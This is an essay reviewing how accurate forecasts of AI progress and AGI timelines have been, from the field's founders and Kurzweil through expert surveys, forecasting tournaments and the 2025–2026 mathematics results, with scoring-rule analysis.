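Researchers made their big revision in the following year or so. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first versions of Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude came out in that period. But as Grace and colleagues note, there were also two widely publicised open letters about AI safety and much discussion of regulation. The timing therefore suggests that generative AI prompted the revision, but it doesn't show whether researchers were responding to what the models could do or to the attention the models were getting.

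Changes in who answered probably explain little of the shift in forecasts. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two and had almost four times as many respondents, but Grace and colleagues checked whether the additional venues had affected opinion and saw no notable difference. Other changes in the sample would probably have had too little effect to matter. For example, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, one of the larger differences between groups. If their share had risen by 20 percentage points, the overall date would have moved by only about two years.

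Bias in who chose to answer is harder to check. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) pointed out that only 15% of the researchers invited had responded. The reader suspected that people unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but comparing response rates can't detect a difference in opinion within a group between those who answered and those who didn't. Still, this bias would have to have grown a lot in a year to produce a 13-year shift. It could have grown somewhat if ChatGPT made worried researchers keener to fill in surveys.

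I find the forecasts for individual tasks more informative. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Researchers expected AI to be able to do most of the tasks within ten years. If they had shortened every expected wait by a third, as they did for the two general questions, the date for a task ten years away would have moved more than three years earlier.

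Researchers changed their forecasts for general intelligence much more than their forecasts for particular tasks. This was probably reasonable in part, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were evidence that one system can do many things, which need not change a forecast about folding laundry. Mood probably also affects the general forecasts more, because nobody has a detailed model of high-level machine intelligence to check them against.

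Researchers' forecasts in the surveys seem too spread out to support another possibility, that forecasters are herding around a consensus. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of the researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

Shared influence is a more serious worry for the individuals in FutureSearch's chart, many of whom read one another and cite the same few measurements. When their forecasts all move earlier in the same four months, a reader can't count each move as separate confirmation. The chart would look the same whether they had copied each other or looked independently at the same impressive models.

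Forecasters have different incentives. A company that needs investors benefits from early dates, and so does a campaigner who wants attention for the risks, while an academic critic has a reputation for scepticism to protect. In 2025, Amodei moved his forecast to a later date, which I wouldn't expect if he were simply choosing dates to attract money. The thousands of researchers in the surveys had little to gain from any particular answer.

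Generative AI, including the publicity around it, probably caused most of the movement in forecasts between 2022 and 2023. Some of that movement was presumably a late reaction to GPT-3, which had been available for two years before researchers' dates moved. Forecasters who revised their dates in 2026 mostly cite mathematics, agents and the speed-up of AI research, and hardly any cite fluent text or pictures.

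### Why do the groups still differ by decades?

The Metaculus median is 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median. Different definitions can't explain this gap, because only the Metaculus milestone requires a robot, which should make its date later.

The wording of the LEAP question explains a little of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, not when it will exist. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045. This kind of wording is easy to misread. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* says the institute had to correct an earlier result because it had presented a forecast of what share of panelists would say something as if it were a plain probability.

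Timing explains little of the gap between the LEAP panel and Metaculus. The LEAP panel answered in April and May 2026, before many of the year's most striking results, but the Metaculus median was already 2033 in February. The two groups were therefore well over a decade apart while looking at much the same evidence.

Selection probably matters more. Someone who thinks AGI is many decades away has little reason to forecast it on a website, so the volunteers who do probably favor early dates. Among 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety who answered a survey in February 2026, the median date for AGI was also 2033. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That bias would also make researchers' dates too early, so correcting for it would not bring them closer to Metaculus's.

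Much of the disagreement is between forecasters in the same group, so the group's median doesn't show it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

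The LEAP panel's forecasts have also changed little. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small for nine months in which AI improved quickly, though they are not directly comparable to changes in an AGI date.

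Forecasters disagree most about what happens once AI can do AI research. Ege Erdil and the members of the AI Futures Project have seen the same benchmark scores, but the project's members expect research to accelerate sharply, and Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, mostly doesn't. If the LEAP experts answered their question again this winter and still said 2050, the most likely reason would be that they also doubt that faster AI research leads quickly to machines that can do every desk job.

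## How good were predictions made before generative AI?

Predictions made before 2022 both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of the field expected human-level machines within a generation, and none appeared. In 2021, forecasters expected AI to improve slowly at mathematics, but within a year AI systems had almost reached the score predicted for 2025.

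### The founders' optimism

The most often quoted prediction is from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960.

Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that he meant anything like HLMI. But people would have a comparative advantage in some work even if machines did every job better, so Simon's remark shows only that he expected people to keep working. By 1980, machines could do very little of the work he had in mind. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would win the world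 chess championship within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, forty years after that prediction.

The other famous prediction may be a fabrication. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying this and later called the quotation "made up". The reporter was careless, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could explore the moon for months. But Minsky had written in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", which was also wrong.

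I. J. Good moved his predictions later over time. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, 24 years away.

Most researchers were probably less optimistic than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Fifty years passed without such machines, so the largest group was right. Muehlhauser also found that the next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow problems. The search for one collection of forecasts found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The common complaint that experts have always said AGI was 20 years away is therefore exaggerated.

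### The pessimists

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic. Stuart Armstrong, who has studied old AI predictions, said in a talk that Dreyfus claimed in 1965 that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential. Dreyfus scorned the chess programs of the day, and in 1967 he lost to a new one, Mac Hack. AI researchers treated the defeat as a refutation, but Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs that existed when he wrote. If he did think that such methods could never produce strong chess, Deep Blue proved him wrong. It relied on hand-written rules and search, much like the early programs, but had far more computing power.

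Dreyfus did better on general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's 1965 report unconvincing, but came to think that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the hand-written rules of the time. This was a serious mistake, because only the narrower claim has held up well.

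Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, avoided this mistake. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of machine, in which no component has an easily described function. Modern neural networks fit this description quite well, although they run on ordinary digital chips.

Pessimism later became common. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that 41% of the 123 people who answered said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Those answers can't be proved wrong yet, but few forecasters would now defend them with much confidence.

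### Do experts always say twenty years?

Famous quotations are a poor sample of past predictions because people remember the silliest ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

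In Armstrong and Sotala's study, the most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. This accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

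The finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) points out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala misread a column as showing whether each person was an expert, when it actually recorded how they arrived at the prediction. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

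Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead. The groups seem to differ, but the data are sparse and can't show which group is more accurate. The clustering is still present, but it is weaker and found mainly among people who were already enthusiastic about AGI.

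Even the weaker form is hard to interpret. As on Metaculus, people who expect AI only in the distant future may not bother to give a date. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a cleaned version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews. Failed predictions also resemble current ones partly because the failures were bound to be short-range. A prediction made in 1990 for 2050, for example, could not have failed by 2012.

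### Grading Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil has made enough predictions for specific years that other people can grade them. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong divided the 2009 chapter into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers rated them separately, and a later assessment covered 105 predictions for 2019.

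| Predictions for | Who graded them | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second volunteer group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of all their ratings, and the remaining ratings were "cannot decide". Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counts the predictions for 2009 differently, as 147, and rates 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

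The gap comes largely from Kurzweil's generous readings of his own predictions. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He calls a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years. The volunteers' standard would have been more useful to a reader who wanted to know what 2009 would be like.

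Still, 42% is respectable for specific ten-year predictions, many of which sounded odd in 1999. Kurzweil's errors cluster by subject. The volunteers unanimously judged five of his predictions for 2019 false, and all five concerned virtual reality or lifelike three-dimensional calls. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software such as speech recognition and translation. That is mildly encouraging for his forecasts about AI.

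Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI by 2029. That date seemed eccentric in 1999, but it is now only a little earlier than the Metaculus median of April 2030, so forecasters there give slightly less than an even chance of AGI by the end of 2029. He also predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and this has arguably happened already, since GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025. A machine that can do almost anything a person can, including physical work, is much less likely in the next three years. If his predictions tend to come true ten years late, as some readers have suggested, the date becomes 2039. If progress takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, it becomes 2059.

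### The 2016 task predictions

Most long-range predictions can't be checked for decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is more useful because its survey also covered 32 narrower tasks. The 352 machine-learning researchers surveyed in May and June 2016 expected 20 of these tasks to be feasible within ten years.

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions with what had happened by 2023. The table shows some of his results, with a later result for mathematics.

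| Task | Year researchers thought it as likely as not | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 |
| Write simple programs, such as a sorting routine, in Python | 2026 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 or 2022 | Not by 2023 |
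| Beat the best Go players after training on only about 50,000 games | 2024 or 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Compose a song that reaches the US Top 40 | 2026 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2026 |

The Go question was about learning the game efficiently. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a champion two months before the survey, but it had trained on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

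Alexander found that six predictions had been too early and six too late. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) reports a similar result. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible, while the researchers' answers implied about 9. Levermore also calculated the researchers' Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). They scored 0.19, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times longer or shorter would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, so the researchers had no general bias that a simple correction would have fixed.

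Some of this success was probably luck. When researchers answered the same questions in 2022, their typical date was three years later, which suggests that many were partly choosing a wait that sounded reasonable. The comparison also depends on how the question was asked. Alexander and Levermore used only answers from researchers who named a year, which tends to produce earlier dates. Grace and colleagues combined answers to both forms of the question and got 2026 for the school essay, three years too late.

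The balance also hides large errors in opposite directions. AI progressed faster than expected at writing and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics. The largest error was in mathematics, where researchers were about forty years too pessimistic. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is a little cautious about whether AI could get a paper into a top journal by the summer, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November left no reasonable doubt that AI could help produce mathematics at that level.

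### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest in which people with forecasting experience predicted the best scores AI models would achieve on four benchmarks. One was MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems and on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams ranging from high-school to professional level. The first predictions were for scores by 30 June 2022.

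| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes progress on the MATH benchmark as much faster than predicted. The forecasters had expected the odds of a correct answer to double in a year, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold. They had not expected scores to pass 50% until 2025. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside their 90% intervals.

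The prize money was only about $20 per forecaster for each yearly question, so perhaps people didn't try very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid a group of proven forecasters about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be higher than the one AI reached in 2022.

AI specialists would probably have done no better. Steinhardt had thought the contest's forecasts for MATH surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. The exception was the altered images, where AI improved more slowly than forecast, and models' resistance to being fooled was improving more slowly than their capabilities.

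### What follows for today's forecasts?

The founders' failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a confident date for AGI, but they are weaker evidence that AGI is far away. Simon and Minsky mostly expected it to come from hand-written programs, and the failure of those programs is little evidence about networks that learn from data and improve predictably with more computing power.

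However, one of the founders' mistakes doesn't depend on the method. Many of them thought that mastering chess would mean capturing the essence of human thought. A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy": concluding from a simple program's success that a useful thinking machine will follow. Marcus warns against the same mistake when he compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue.

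Forecasters were too pessimistic about mathematics, code and exam questions but too optimistic about laundry, so the later errors don't justify moving every date earlier either. Several of the tasks that AI had not managed by 2023 required an ability close to learning on the job, which is learning from little experience, such as playing an unfamiliar game after ten minutes of practice. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that AI is now gaining this ability, but they came later than researchers had predicted for some easier versions of these tasks.

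Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that people are fairly good at predicting progress that takes only money and hard work, but very bad at predicting progress that needs a new insight. A forecast that extends a trend in computing power is therefore only as good as its case that no further insight is needed. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date. They thought its age hinted that it probably wasn't about to be solved, but it was solved fourteen years later. An unpredictable insight can evidently come much sooner than people expect, as well as much later.

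## How good have predictions been since 2022?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, especially in mathematics. They also greatly underestimated how much money AI companies would earn. The leaders of those companies have mostly made the opposite mistake, predicting dates that were too early. The large effects on jobs and economic output that some people expected have not appeared.

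### Scoring a single forecast

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. In a forecasting tournament three years earlier, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance.

Both groups did badly, and a scoring rule can show how badly. On the Brier score, the squared error that Levermore used to grade the 2016 survey, the superforecasters get (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts get (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. (Developers use the same penalty to train language models.)

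| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, given that AI won gold | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Brier score if it had not | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score, given that AI won gold | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Logarithmic score if it had not | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Under both rules, forecasters score best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has an 8.6% chance of happening can expect a Brier score of 0.079 by reporting 8.6%, 0.086 by reporting 0% and 0.092 by reporting 20%.

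The logarithmic score penalizes near-certainty in a wrong forecast much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who had given AI a 0.1% chance of gold would have a Brier score of almost 1, hardly worse than the superforecasters' 0.95, but a logarithmic score of 6.9, far worse than their 3.8.

The logarithmic score also fits Bayes' rule. The gap between the two groups' scores corresponds to the ratio of their probabilities, 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or 3.7. Based on this question alone, a reader who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. That lead is small, because the superforecasters would have caught up if the groups had given the same two probabilities for twenty other events and none had happened.

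### The 2022 tournament

The question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* grades predictions on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers, including four about what AI would achieve.

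| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but that calculation is valid only if the four results were independent. They weren't, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all four.

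Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappears. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and forecasters who gave low probabilities scored well on those.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. The forecasters greatly overestimated green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024 those machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

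Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had a close to zero correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The organisers had hoped that this accuracy would show whose views of the distant future to trust, but it did not.

### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI to the public, surveyed people about how AI would progress in 2025. The survey had 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so the group was far more bullish than the researchers in the big surveys. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

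| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
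| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result, and those made afterwards were a little above it. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents had not looked at the trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

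Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, very close to the ideal 80%. On revenue, only 58% did.

The revenue forecast was little more than half the actual figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct total would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual figure.

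By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern about AI. A few predicted that more than 5% of Americans would be worried, because they expected AI to start taking jobs that year and the public to notice.

### The LEAP panel

The experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel answered later and were further off. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how long METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

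The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If METR's November figure of about a week is a 50% horizon, as seems likely, the 80% horizon is already somewhere near eight hours.

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has since graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers eighteen months of progress.

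| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others less | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, most others less | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Todd 6 hours, most others about 3 | Past 3 hours by May |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most said 4% | 5.7% |
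| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For three of his own five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he gave. The other two forecasts, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

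A scorecard from October is bound to catch more forecasts that were too low than too high, though. Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts for the end of 2026, of which five are too low and five too high. By October, AI may already have passed some of the low ones, so a grader can mark them wrong. The high ones can't be marked wrong until the year is over. Todd's guess of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too high. But this bias can't explain the misses on questions that closed in 2025, or a FrontierMath score nearly three times his forecast.

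### AI 2027 and the company leaders

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, described how AI would progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027, using numbers where possible. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on the measurable quantities was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in, and Todd quotes a later range of 70% to 90%. If progress since publication continued at 65% of the predicted pace, an event predicted for spring 2027 would happen in spring 2028; at 90%, it would happen in mid-2027.

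Progress varied widely across the predictions behind this average. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-Bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Revenue exceeded the forecast. The scenario had its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Counting each prediction separately, instead of each category, changes the grade to a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

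In February, the authors thought that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, their group judged that events were five months ahead of the scenario. A single grade for a forecast with this many parts isn't very stable. Still, the scenario has done very well for a story that many readers took for science fiction, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

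Company leaders have a worse reputation. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September. Only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. One of the four misses was an old prediction about radiologists. The other three came from company leaders:

- Dario Amodei, on AI writing 90% of code by 2025;
- Sam Altman, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025;
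- Elon Musk, on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The ledger's one-in-five hit rate sounds much worse than Todd's verdict that predictions were "only a little" too optimistic. The two differ because the ledger picks the most attention-grabbing claims and marks each as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months. Amodei's prediction fits this rule fairly well, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but Musk's is still false on most readings.

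Forecasters who expected little change in the wider economy have done well so far. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most other forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or output by now, and there hasn't been one.

### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054. The usual examples are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize offered by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000.

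The mathematician Daniel Litt was sceptical too. In March 2025, he made fun of the grander claims about AI online, and the discussion that followed led him to bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026.

A few people expected faster progress. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. In July, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a prediction about AI mathematics that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy" but that Todd now considers one of the few good ones.

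LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters that August and September on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. Both groups' median probability of this happening by 2030 was about 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

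These forecasts were less pessimistic than they look, because a problem counted as solved only when the Clay institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published. It took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems already solved. The superforecaster in the interview, Dan Mayland, noticed this rule and gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He had also given Hassabis's remark a lot of weight and was surprised that others hadn't.

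In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the geometry conjecture that Wiblin discussed. Scientific American reports that in a supervised round of the First Proof test, at least one AI system correctly answered six or seven of ten new research problems, though the systems also produced a lot of rubbish.

In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised a related lower bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

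A month later, OpenAI solved a different Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. This was about twenty months after Hassabis's remark, though the solution came from a company other than his. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, was more impressed by the checking. OpenAI verified its 166-page proof with the program Lean in 17 hours. Cook estimates that people would have needed about 132,800 hours to translate it into a form Lean can check, assuming one working week per textbook page and twenty times as long per page of research. Person-hours and computer time aren't equivalent, but the difference is enormous. It helps explain why forecasters were so far off, because when checking is fast, a model can try a great many arguments and keep the ones that work.

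In October, OpenAI released 706 more results at once. Even then, few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved next. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

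On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward the full problem and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed it the next day. Nobody can yet explain it in ordinary terms. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

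Hours later, another mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Experts are still reading it. If it is correct, a person could solve the problem without AI in 2026, and Alpöge's proof would be slightly weaker evidence that AI can do what people can't.

The researchers' median forecast of 2054 was thirty years away. If the chance of success were the same every year, that would mean about a 4.5% chance of success within two years. Taken alone, neither that forecast nor the superforecasters' 10% was especially bad. But the Olympiad, FrontierMath, Navier–Stokes and Riemann all surprised forecasters in the same direction, which is much harder to attribute to bad luck.

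The pessimists could still score well. Todd calls his own estimate, a 7% chance by December 2027, "woefully off". If he was answering the LEAP question, it will almost certainly resolve to no, because no solution from 2026 can satisfy the two-year rule by then, and he would get an excellent Brier score of 0.005. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) also has strict conditions. The system must work independently and its proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that Alpöge guided doesn't count. The median estimate from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

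### Are the AGI dates too late as well?

The forecasting data don't show that people who underestimated progress on benchmarks also expect AGI too late. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was unrelated to long-range views. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmarks no better than people who expected it later.

Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive but much less about how fast benchmark scores will rise. It explains that Erdil considers the scores weaker evidence than Lifland does of how close AI is to doing people's jobs.

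How much forecasters should revise their timelines therefore depends on what they thought the remaining time was needed for. Suppose three people each expected AGI in 20 years, and then learn that AI is improving at well-defined tasks twice as fast as they had thought.

| What the 20 years were for | New wait |
|---|---|
| Getting better at well-defined tasks | 10 years |
| 10 years of that, then 10 years of solving something else, such as learning on the job | 15 years |
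| Both at once, with the other problem taking all 20 years | 20 years |

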